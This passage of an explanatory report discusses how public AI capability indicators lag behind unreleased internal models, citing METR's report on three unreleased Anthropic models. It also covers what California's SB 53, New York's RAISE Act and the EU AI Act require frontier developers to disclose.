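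Three months later, Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. If Cotra and Anthropic disagree, it may be because they read the threshold differently, so developers should define in advance which measurement would count as crossing it.

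### Unreleased models and public indicators

Most public indicators include only models that outsiders can test, so they lag behind the models developers have. METR's report shows this gap unusually clearly. The Indian Express describes three unreleased Anthropic models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

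Leaving out these models affects the apparent speed of progress as well as the level. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes the newer internal models. Zvi adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The internal results make this much less plausible.

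The lag depends on how long a company waits before releasing a model. At the ECI frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a four-month delay produces a lag of about five points, and at twice that pace, about nine. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, so a public chart could show about half the horizon of the company's internal model at the recent pace, or about a quarter at twice that pace. These figures are an illustration rather than an estimate for Anthropic, whose unreleased models have no public ECI scores.

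Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, points out that AI companies can run their models with far more computing power than ordinary customers can afford, so their staff may get better results even from a model that everyone can use. A public indicator should therefore be labelled "best model tested by outsiders", with the date of the test, because readers may otherwise assume it shows the most capable AI in existence.

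### What the law requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

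The Act does not require a benchmark score or any other standard measure of capability, so two companies can both comply with reports that readers can't compare. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

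A developer must publish a report when it makes a model available to others. For models it uses only internally, a large developer regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but the public doesn't see these summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including its requirement that large developers publish their safety frameworks. These developers will have to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports, which could eventually give readers a comparison across companies that the companies don't provide individually.

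The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

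None of these three laws requires a company to tell the public that it has an unreleased model far more capable than its products. Anthropic's customers learned about Models 2, 3 and 4 because the company had invited METR in and allowed that part of the report to be published.
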